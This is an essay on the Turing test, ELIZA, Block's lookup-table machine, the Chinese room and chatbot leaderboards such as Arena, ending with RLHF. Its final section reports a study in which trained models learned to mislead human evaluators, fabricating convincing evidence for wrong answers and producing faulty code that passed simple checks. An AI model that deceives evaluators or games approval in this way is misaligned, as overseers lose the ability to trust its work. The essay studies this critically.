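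Turing had tried an early version of the game with a player that learned nothing. In 1948 he described an experiment in which a weak chess player, C, plays against either another weak player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules. He reported that C may find it quite hard to tell which opponent he has, and said he had carried out a less idealized form of the experiment himself. The game was restricted to chess, but the paper machine, like ELIZA, followed rules that a person had written.

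*Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio discussion, returned to the question of method. Max Newman, a mathematician who worked with Turing at Manchester, said that, as he understood the test, nobody was allowed to "go behind the scenes" and criticise how the machine reached its answers. According to Proudfoot, Turing agreed. If so, he can hardly have wanted to disqualify a machine for its method.

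These passages suggest that Turing strongly preferred learning machines and predicted that learning would be the way to succeed, but they don't establish that a machine must learn to qualify for the test. Such a requirement would also change the test, because judges who see only typed messages can't tell how someone built the machine. Somebody else would have to inspect it first, and the test would lose much of its appeal because the conversation alone would no longer decide the result.

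A strict rule would also call into question the passes by language models. They learned language from text, so they meet the learning requirement far better than ELIZA does. But a persona prompt that asks for spelling mistakes closely resembles the "special coaching" that Turing thought a well-taught machine could do without. GPT-4.5 had less coaching without the persona, and judges then usually recognized it as the machine.

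Gonçalves doesn't discuss persona prompts, but he writes that language models can now pass the test. He even considers it a scientific discovery that a machine can master language from patterns of use instead of handwritten rules. He could defend both the rule and the claim that models pass by comparing the prompt to a director's notes, which describe the person to play but rely on the actor already being able to act. This reply is sensible, and it is stronger when the model writes its own prompt, as ChatGPT 5.2 did for the Finnish test. But it doesn't clearly distinguish preparing a machine for the test from engineering it to pass.

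Defenders of Turing's test can run ELIZA under conditions close to those he proposed and point out that it usually fails, so they don't need a rule about how a program is engineered.

### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

Gonçalves also argues that Turing knew about the ELIZA effect long before ELIZA existed. In his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing wrote that playing chess against a paper machine gives "a definite feeling" of competing with something alive. In the report's last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that whether people regard a thing's behaviour as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Two people could therefore disagree about the same object because one of them had worked out the rules it follows.

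The remark shows that Turing knew observers could attribute life to a machine, but his conclusion from this is less clear. The philosopher Peter Millican takes the section as a warning against prejudice. Proudfoot thinks Turing meant that the observer's response is part of what intelligence is.

Proudfoot's *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) explains this by comparison with colour. On one common theory, a thing is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. Philosophers call such a concept *response-dependent*. Proudfoot attributes a similar criterion to Turing, under which a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average judge in a real imitation game with no restriction on subject. The criterion gives only a sufficient condition, so a machine that fails might still think.

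This reading explains why the test hides the machine, pairs it with a human and has it try to deceive a judge. If Turing had only wanted to measure what a machine can do, he could have set it a series of problems without any of these arrangements. They make more sense if he wanted to measure the judge's reaction.

Proudfoot's view can also account for ELIZA's users. A white wall that looks red under a red lamp isn't red, because the light isn't normal. Similarly, the reactions of someone who has no reason to suspect a program, or who has agreed to play a psychiatric patient, don't show that the program thinks. On this view, only an unrestricted imitation game provides the right conditions.

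She argues that those conditions also protect the judge from the ELIZA effect. Judges are suspicious because they don't want to be embarrassed by calling a machine human. They also question both witnesses, so any general tendency to see a mind behind the words should help the human as much as the machine. But questioning both gives less protection than it seems to, because a machine can learn to exploit that tendency better than a person does. Judges decided that GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt was the human more often than they chose the actual person.

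A more basic difficulty is that seeming human is different from seeming intelligent. Some judges thought ELIZA was too rude to be a modern AI, so it seemed human to them, but hardly intelligent. A judge could also correctly identify GPT-4o as the machine while admiring its answers. Wheeler points out in *Deceptive Appearances* (2020) that, in Proudfoot's criterion, to "appear intelligent" just means to mislead the judge at least as often as the man does in the original game. Treating seeming human and seeming intelligent as the same was natural in 1950, because no machine could talk. Today the verdict in a Turing test is poor evidence of whether the judge found the machine intelligent.

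### Could the judge's response be wrong?

If an improved ELIZA, still made of keywords and templates, passed in a real, unrestricted game, Proudfoot's criterion would imply that it could think. She would say that this is very unlikely, and she rejects an earlier argument by Gonçalves that her reading would count "mechanical parrots" as thinking. She sees no reason to expect canned remarks to do better than other methods when judges may ask about anything. ELIZA's scores support her, but they don't settle whether a program that did pass could think.

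Wheeler agrees that Turing's concept of intelligence depends on observers' responses, but gives those responses a smaller role. He compares intelligence with water. People first picked out water by how it looks, feels and tastes, and chemists later found that it is H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different chemical make-up would not be water. On this account, a judge provisionally counts the machine as intelligent, assuming that it has the right kind of computation inside. If an inspection showed otherwise, people could withdraw that verdict.

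Wheeler's account would rule out the improved ELIZA, because an engineer who inspected the program would find the templates and call it fool's gold. But the engineer would need to know what kind of computation makes something intelligent, and Wheeler leaves that open. His account also leaves the final judgment to someone who examines the machine's inner workings, which Newman thought the test did not allow.

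However, Wheeler has a good argument against the view that judges' responses alone determine whether a machine is intelligent. Turing believed that experts who refuse to call any machine intelligent could be mistaken. If intelligence consists only in how average judges respond, these experts are wrong simply because they disagree with people who know less. It is more natural to say that they have missed something about the machine, which implies that its intelligence depends on more than judges' responses.

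Rapaport argues that whether people take a system to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence is, because it determines whether they trust what the system tells them. He describes a user who talked to ELIZA in the character of Hamlet. Near the end, the program repeated a remark from earlier in the conversation, and the chance combination gave the user a new idea about the play. "How interesting! I never thought of that!" the user wrote. Rapaport comments that this revealed more about the user than about the program.

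That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on responses alone. The user's response was genuine, and the idea may have been good, but neither is a reason to trust ELIZA about *Hamlet*. We can't explain why without mentioning what the program can and can't do.

Rapaport in effect accepts this when he lists 18 things an incredulous judge should look for, including the ability to remember what one is told, draw inferences, revise beliefs and care about truth. ELIZA would fail quickly. His advice to err on the side of incredulity is good, but it depends on a standard for judges that comes from a view of what intelligence involves. A judge who follows the list is looking for much of what "understanding" means in the argument from ELIZA, so choosing such a judge reintroduces the question of what the machine can really do.

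### Average judges or experts?

Turing wanted average judges who were not experts on machines, because he worried that experts would explain intelligence away. In the 1952 discussion, he observed that once people can see cause and effect working in a brain, they stop regarding it as thinking and call it "unimaginative donkey-work". Gonçalves connects this with the AI effect, in which people say that a task requires intelligence until a machine can do it, and then decide that it didn't.

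Gonçalves suggests a further reason for using ordinary people as judges, which is that a pass would also be a sign that public opinion has changed. Turing had predicted that by the end of the century, educated people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Proudfoot doubts that Turing cared much about public opinion, since he called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

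A ban on experts protects a clever machine from prejudice, but ELIZA shows that it also protects a program with no understanding behind its replies. Readers who had "found out the rules" by following the published ones had good reason to stop being impressed, since they had not explained away a real ability. They judged the program more accurately than the users it impressed.

The standard set by an "average" judge also changes as people's experience of machines changes. If ELIZA had fooled the average judge of 1966 under proper conditions, Proudfoot's criterion would seem to make it intelligent then, even though the same program fails today. A defender of the criterion could specify judges from a particular period, but would need a reason to choose that period over another.

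Much of the dispute disappears if one separates knowing how a program works from being good at finding out whether another person understands a subject. Turing excluded people who know about machines. Rapaport similarly explains that his incredulous judge needs expertise about intelligence, not necessarily about computers. An experienced teacher or barrister may never have written code, yet know to follow up on a vague answer and to make a witness apply a claim to a new case.

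Such a judge would still fit Turing's 1952 description, though perhaps not his 1950 request for an "average" one. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, and people don't usually choose examiners at random. Jones and Bergen did not recruit their judges for skill in questioning, so their results don't show how well GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 would do against skilled examiners.

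## Could a machine survive unlimited questioning and still understand nothing?

A machine could in principle answer every question sensibly and understand nothing, but the clearest example would need more storage than the universe can hold. ELIZA can't settle the question because it would always fail a long test with perfect judges, so philosophers have argued about imaginary machines that never give a bad answer.

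### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) cited ELIZA as a reason to remove human judges from the Turing test. He called the program "totally without intelligence", yet it was remarkably good at fooling people in short conversations. Whether a machine thinks does not seem to depend on how gullible people are. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

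Block therefore granted defenders of the test a definition of a "sensible" reply that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, although they have never had one. He then considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including questions the judge happens not to ask.

To refute that view, Block imagined all the strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. Their number is finite because a typist can press only so many keys in that time. A very large, well-funded team picks out the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. The team might keep the replies consistent by writing down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

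The machine stores all these conversations. When the judge types sentence A, it finds the ones that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge then types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this process for the whole hour.

This machine always has a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until people find out how he does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

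He doesn't require that process to resemble a human one. If Martians wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he would call them intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He considers the machine unintelligent because looking up a string is too simple a process. He adds that it would be just as unintelligent if the table had arisen by accident, without any programmers.

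A judge who could ask questions forever would eventually reach the end of the machine's lookup table. But people couldn't keep answering forever either. Block points out that few could pass a test lasting ninety years, and nobody could pass one lasting five hundred. A long enough table is at least conceivable for any test that a person could finish.

### How big would the table be?

Block cites an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

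A short test needs a smaller table, but still an impossible one. The machine can save space by storing a single reply to each remark, so that only the judge's remarks multiply the possibilities. Suppose the judge types just four sentences of 20 words. The machine then needs a final reply for each of

(10^15)^4 = 10^60

possible sequences. That is about a thousand times the number of atoms in the Sun, and a fifth sentence would multiply it by another 10^15. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gets a much larger figure. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and estimates that there are about 10^367 possible messages for a single turn.

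Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. This answers anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to answer sensibly, since a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too, but it is weaker against Turing, who probably didn't offer a definition. McDermott quotes Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing only needed to claim that any actual machine that does well in the game thinks. A machine that can't exist doesn't refute that claim.

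Block also suggested that a smaller machine might be enough, because people in a long test get bored, misread questions and ramble. It could combine a modest number of stored conversations with "a bag of tricks of the sort used in Weizenbaum's program". McDermott doubts that tricks would help much. For example, a program can save the judge's name and insert it later, so it doesn't need a separate set of conversations for every name. But this only merges conversations that are identical except for the name.

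He suspects that people who expect a trivial program to pass imagine that an ELIZA ten times as long would survive ten times as many minutes. They have no reason to expect this, because each extra sentence from the judge multiplies the number of possible conversations.

ELIZA and Block's machine have opposite weaknesses. ELIZA's rules take up little space and produce a reply to any line, because the gaps in its patterns accept any words, but many of the replies aren't sensible. Block's machine always replies sensibly, but only because it has an impossibly large table. A machine that replied sensibly to almost anything and was small enough to exist would have to work differently from both.

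### Shieber's statistical argument

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that a pass can still show, with a tiny chance of error, that a machine has a general ability to reply sensibly and hasn't memorized its replies.

He borrows from theoretical computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines have different structures. Victoria secretly chooses one, scrambles its layout and asks him which one it was. If the structures differ, Peter can work out the answer every time. If they are the same, the scrambled drawing gives him no clue and he has to guess. He would then have about one chance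 in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

Shieber applies similar reasoning to the Turing test. Say that a machine has a general ability if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge tries k conversations chosen at random, and the machine does well in more than three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the general ability would do this is less than

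e^(-k/16)

With 100 conversations, that is about one in 500. With 1,000, it is about one in 10^27.

A big enough table would also have this general ability, so Shieber uses physics to rule it out. He estimates, very generously, that the universe could store 10^200 bits of information. English carries about one bit per character, so there are roughly 2^n different messages of n characters. The table would no longer fit in the universe once the judge has used about 670 characters, or 140 words. Storing replies to only half the conversations hardly helps, because one more character doubles the number of possible conversations.

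The judge would need less than a minute at speaking speed, or three and a half minutes typing 40 words a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much as Shieber supposes, about 800 words would be enough.

The weak point is the random choice of conversations, since real judges don't choose their questions at random. In most of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the judges made small talk, and they seldom tested reasoning. A machine could prepare for small talk with far less storage than it would need for every possible subject. Shieber makes a related point about rigged demonstrations. If the questioner sticks to topics the program can handle, the transcript looks impressive but isn't evidence of the program's general ability. This is also a reason not to judge ELIZA by the conversation Weizenbaum published.

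Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other argument against the test might succeed. Ruling out memorized replies still doesn't establish that a machine understands. Block had also considered a similar proposal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to count a machine as intelligent only if the resources it needs don't grow exponentially. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He is right, but the concession does little to weaken the case for the test if a judge can check the condition by asking questions.

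The same arithmetic shows that a large language model isn't Block's machine. The biggest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable values, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A table of that size would be too small once the judge had typed about 43 characters, or nine words. Language models reply sensibly to new messages much longer than that, so they can't be looking up whole conversations.

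Language models may still repeat memorized text when a question is familiar, and then Block's comparison with the chess player fits. But no programmer wrote their replies in advance. Block allowed that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems could have an intelligence of its own. Counting replies can't show whether language models have the "richness" of processing that he required, and he admitted that he couldn't say exactly what this richness was.

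### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the best-known argument that a machine could pass the Turing test without understanding. Searle directed the argument at computer programs in general and named ELIZA among them. His main example was a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program can answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so. ELIZA can't do this. The question "Did the man eat the hamburger" contains none of the therapist script's keywords, so ELIZA would print a stock remark.

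Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes other symbols back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

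According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, does understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Searle's opponents could say that he now contains two systems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Insisting that the Chinese system must understand because it passes the Turing test would beg the question, since the two sides disagree about whether passing the test shows understanding.

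That complaint is fair, but Searle's own answer has a similar gap. He argues that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him can, which is the claim his opponents deny. His description of the Chinese system covers only what he notices as he follows the rules. The thought experiment makes it very plausible that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but it doesn't settle whether the system does.

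McDermott defends Block's table in a similar way. Suppose scientists write a program that works as a human mind does. An automatic procedure could convert it into a table that gives the same replies for an hour. McDermott asks why the table wouldn't have mental states if the original program does. He thinks people dismiss the table because they look at the simple lookup procedure and ignore the table as a whole. But two things that give the same answers can still differ in other respects. For example, a calculator works out 7 times 8, while a printed multiplication table just lists the result.

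Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to real things such as hamburgers. Searle replied that he could do the computer's job inside the robot too, and that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols.

Searle accepted behaviour as some evidence of a mind. If a robot behaved just like a person, he wrote, we would find it "irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would drop that conclusion if he learned that a formal program explained everything the robot did.

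ELIZA's failures don't support Searle's argument. ELIZA can't draw inferences or notice contradictions, and anyone who types to it can discover this. The Chinese room could do both, so Searle must be asking for something more. He calls it intentionality, meaning that thoughts are about things in the world. Block also denies that passing the Turing test is enough, but unlike Searle, he holds that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

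If Searle is right, his argument applies to every language model that produces its answers solely by running a program, however good those answers are. It therefore can't be used to find out which models reason better than others. Some people dismiss language models by saying that their output is nothing but statistical prediction. Rapaport compares this with the claim that human thought is nothing but neurons firing. Even if both claims are true, we can't conclude from either whether the resulting behaviour is intelligent.

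### Friendly conversation and aggressive probing

Dennett defended the Turing test in his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?* In a passage that Shieber quotes, he called it "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and challenged anyone to improve on it. He thought hard, unexpected questions would defeat a machine that relied on tricks.

He explained this with a quick test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A place that can offer all of these on any day almost certainly has much else that great cities have, even though these things don't make a city great and a village could arrange them with enough warning. Similarly, a machine that can explain an unfamiliar joke and then answer an awkward question about it probably has many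 abilities that the judge hasn't tested.

The argument depends on judges who ask such questions. Rapaport credits Dennett with distinguishing "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing". *ELIZA Reinterpreted* quotes an interview in which Weizenbaum gave a good example of the friendly kind. A guest at a cocktail party doesn't fully understand a remark but manages a suitable reply, and the conversation continues for quite a long time. An aggressive prober would ask the guest what he thought the remark meant. ELIZA can get through a friendly conversation, but it has no way to answer that question.

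Language models can answer a judge's initial question, so judges have to probe further. Turing imagined a judge who asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not "a spring day", and a witness who replies, "It wouldn't scan." Rapaport wonders whether such an answer from a language model would really explain its choice. He describes how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. It answered that the person in the text, Vera T. Sós, had a woman's name.

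Fortnow thought the model was making a good effort to explain itself. Rapaport suggests that it may have made up a reason afterwards, as some patients do after surgery to separate the two halves of their brain. The answer is still some evidence of competence, because it correctly connects a name with a pronoun. But the conversation can't show whether that connection produced the translation. That would take evidence from inside the model.

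Language models also make it harder to ask an unexpected question. Almost any question outside ELIZA's script is unexpected for ELIZA, but a language model's training data may include a puzzle that the judge thinks is obscure. A correct answer to a well-known puzzle is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than a correct answer to one the judge has just invented.

### Questions about a human life

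In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepted that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. But he worried that hard questions could expose an intelligent machine merely because it hadn't lived as a human.

He called such questions "subcognitive", because they depend on associations that people form without conscious reasoning. For example, a judge could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. Most English speakers have a feeling about this, though they couldn't explain it. A judge who had collected people's ratings in advance could compare the witness's answer with them. French's later paper *Peeking Behind the Screen* calls the test too hard for any machine that isn't "a physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves".

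In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney replied that these associations leave traces in what people write. He showed that a program with no body could answer a sample of such questions using statistics on which words occurred together across 350 million web pages.

The rejoinder, *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, reported that the program failed even on simple questions because it ignored context and how the words in a question were related. The paper added that a clever judge could unmask the program even if it got many of the answers right.

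Language models learn from text too, but they take account of context, which weakens this objection. Jones and Bergen's judges got poor results from questions about human experience, which also counts against French's prediction. This evidence isn't decisive, because asking about human experience is different from asking for ratings of invented cereal names, and the judges had no human ratings to compare the answers with.

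French's worry matters most when a machine fails. ELIZA would do badly on his questions, but so might an intelligent machine with a very different history. Dennett's probing is therefore a better test of understanding when the questions don't depend on the witness's past. For example, a judge could explain the rules of a new game and ask whether a certain move is allowed.

### Why ELIZA doesn't settle the question

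ELIZA's case shows that seeming human doesn't guarantee understanding. It doesn't show that whatever seems human lacks understanding, which would be, in the notation used earlier:

for every x, if H(x) then not U(x).

If one machine could pass a Turing test without understanding anything, it wouldn't follow that everything that passes lacks understanding. People also take the test's human witnesses for human, and those witnesses do understand.

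ELIZA's successes might still make a pass weaker evidence of understanding, depending on how often programs like ELIZA pass. A single win means little, since even ELIZA sometimes wins. But if its true win rate is the 23% it scored in the five-minute games, the chance that it would win at least half of 100 games is less than one in a hundred million. A system that wins half of them is therefore very unlikely to be as easy to recognize as ELIZA. It could still be much better than ELIZA at small talk but no better at drawing inferences, because judges who mostly make small talk would seldom notice that weakness.

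## Do users' ratings of chatbots measure competence or impression?

Users' ratings of chatbots measure both competence and impression, and the balance depends on how easily the user can check the answer. Someone who asks for a computer program can run it to see whether it works, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar illness has to judge mostly by how the answer reads.

Most evaluations of chatbots in conversation now have people choose which of two answers they prefer, not which partner is human. The best-known example is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. By June 2026, users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Arena had also become a business, with annualized revenue of $100 million from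 selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies.

### From votes to scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any request and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The screen looks much like the one in a three-party Turing test, except that both witnesses are machines. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to apply the same marking scheme.

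Counting each model's wins would be unfair to a model that mostly met strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a score R, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B - R_A)/400))

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a 400-point lead in these scores means odds of about 10 to 1 that the higher-scoring chatbot wins a vote.

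Suppose A wins 75 of its 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of its 90 votes against C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, which gives A a lead of 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points. B's odds against C are 2 to 1, which gives B a lead of about 120 points. If B's score is 1000, then A has 1191 and C has 880. A leads C by 311 points, so the formula predicts that A would win about 86% of votes against C, even if no user has compared the two directly.

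The scores are purely relative. Adding 100 points to every model's score wouldn't change any of the predictions, so a model can have the top score without giving good answers. One of two answers can win the vote even if both are wrong.

Users do judge whether the answers are acceptable when they vote "both are bad", but their standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, so new, fussier users can't fully explain the increase.

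Users' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Comparing answers therefore seems more stable than rating them "good" or "bad", which partly reflects what people are used to. Replies in ELIZA's style similarly lost their charm between the 1960s and the 1990s.

### Longer answers and better formatting

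In the summer of 2024, some small, cheap models ranked higher on Arena than many people thought they deserved. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, investigated whether the style of the models' answers was the reason. Their method, called style control, estimates how much voters reward an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

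For length, the method replaces the difference in scores, R_A - R_B, with

R_A - R_B + g × (L_A - L_B)/(L_A + L_B)

where L is the length of each answer and g is the reward for length. The computer estimates g from the votes together with the scores. Dividing by the total length makes the same difference count for more between short answers. An answer of 40 words against one of 20 gives a value of 0.33, but 520 words against 500 gives only 0.02.

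In an invented example, g is 150 points and models A and B have equal scores. If A's answer is twice as long as B's, A gets the equivalent of 50 extra points and should win about 57% of the votes. Without style control, the method would wrongly count this advantage as part of A's strength.

When Li and colleagues applied style control to the real votes, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rose, as did the largest Llama 3.1. On a subset of difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. The site's team later extended the method to emoji and positive tone, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

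These adjustments can also remove too much. A long answer may win because it explains each step of a solution, in which case voters are rewarding its content. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomized trials to solve it. Style control also cannot correct for voters believing a false answer that is short and plain.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) gives more direct evidence. Wu and Aji had machines write answers with particular faults and asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. The raters judged answers with factual errors less harshly than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A reader can see bad grammar at a glance, but must know or look up the facts to notice a false answer.

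### The dispute over the leaderboard

A high position on Arena is valuable to AI companies, so they have a reason to aim for votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models, argued that the site's practices helped a few large companies do this. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena.

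Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which a company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish a score only for the version it released. They counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

The best of several scores tends to be too high, because luck affects every score. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

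LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. LMArena said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for. It also argued that luck averages out as new votes arrive, and estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to suggest a much larger advantage, but their figures were inconsistent: about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed.

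LMArena is probably right that the effect of luck fades as more votes come in. But private testing also lets a company find the version that voters actually like best, and more votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a good thing, because a benchmark should help developers identify their best models. Private testing does that if the version people like best is also the most competent.

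Another experiment by Singh and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material but varied the share that came from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
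|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the exam results got slightly worse. The companies with the most Arena data could benefit most from this kind of training. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with freely available weights had together received 30%.

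LMArena replied that no people voted in this experiment. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of another small model, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures. The copies trained on Arena material may also have become better at what users ask for, which a multiple-choice exam wouldn't detect. So the experiment shows that a model can do far better in comparisons without gaining knowledge, but it doesn't show that the answers only made a better impression.

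By the autumn of 2026, the leading models' scores were so close that the order meant little. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary on a Chinese news site, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first overall in the week to 6 September, with 1507 points. Anthropic's older and cheaper Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505, a difference well within the margin of error. All the top ten had at least 1492, within 15 points of the leader, and by the Bradley-Terry formula a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of votes.

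Even the 11 points that LMArena conceded would cover most of that range. But the two leaders had about 27,000 and 72,000 votes, so luck should affect their scores much less than the score of a model with 3,000. Their near-tie could mean that they are equally competent, that most users' requests are too easy to separate them, or that voters can't tell which of two very good answers is correct.

### Do voters notice mistakes?

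The best evidence that users' ratings measure competence comes from Chiang and colleagues, who gave a random sample of Arena comparisons to graduate students at Berkeley. These experts did not know which models had written the answers, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. The original voters agreed with each expert between 73% and 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other in 79% of the comparisons for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

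Those figures are less reassuring than they look, because every comparison was between GPT-4 Turbo and a much weaker model. The experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 82% to 89% of cases. Leaving ties aside, someone who always chose it without reading the answers would have agreed with the experts more often than the real voters did. The study shows that voters can usually recognize a much better model, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a subtle mistake in one of two good answers.

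Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, was far more critical. It disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined, and accused voters of favoring answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. I give this result less weight than the Berkeley study because it depends on the judgement of Surge AI's own staff, and the company benefits commercially when people distrust unpaid voters.

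### Training a model to win approval

Developers also use ratings to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and a second program learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, the model can learn to make it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this question with two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and gave an argument for each answer. The other wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct and ten minutes for a program, and they were paid more when they were right. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were correct.

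The evaluators approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, but the work was hardly more correct. The table shows how the evaluators' judgement changed. The last column covers only the cases that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong work that evaluators accepted |
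|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance, since a coin toss would have been wrong half the time. When the trained model defended a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the few simple checks that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less.

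Researchers who reviewed the study's code in 2025 reported on the forum LessWrong that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic. They corrected one of the experiments, ran it again and found no evidence of the effect. The original evaluators also had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models more misleading, though the evaluators' errors show how far approval and correctness can diverge.

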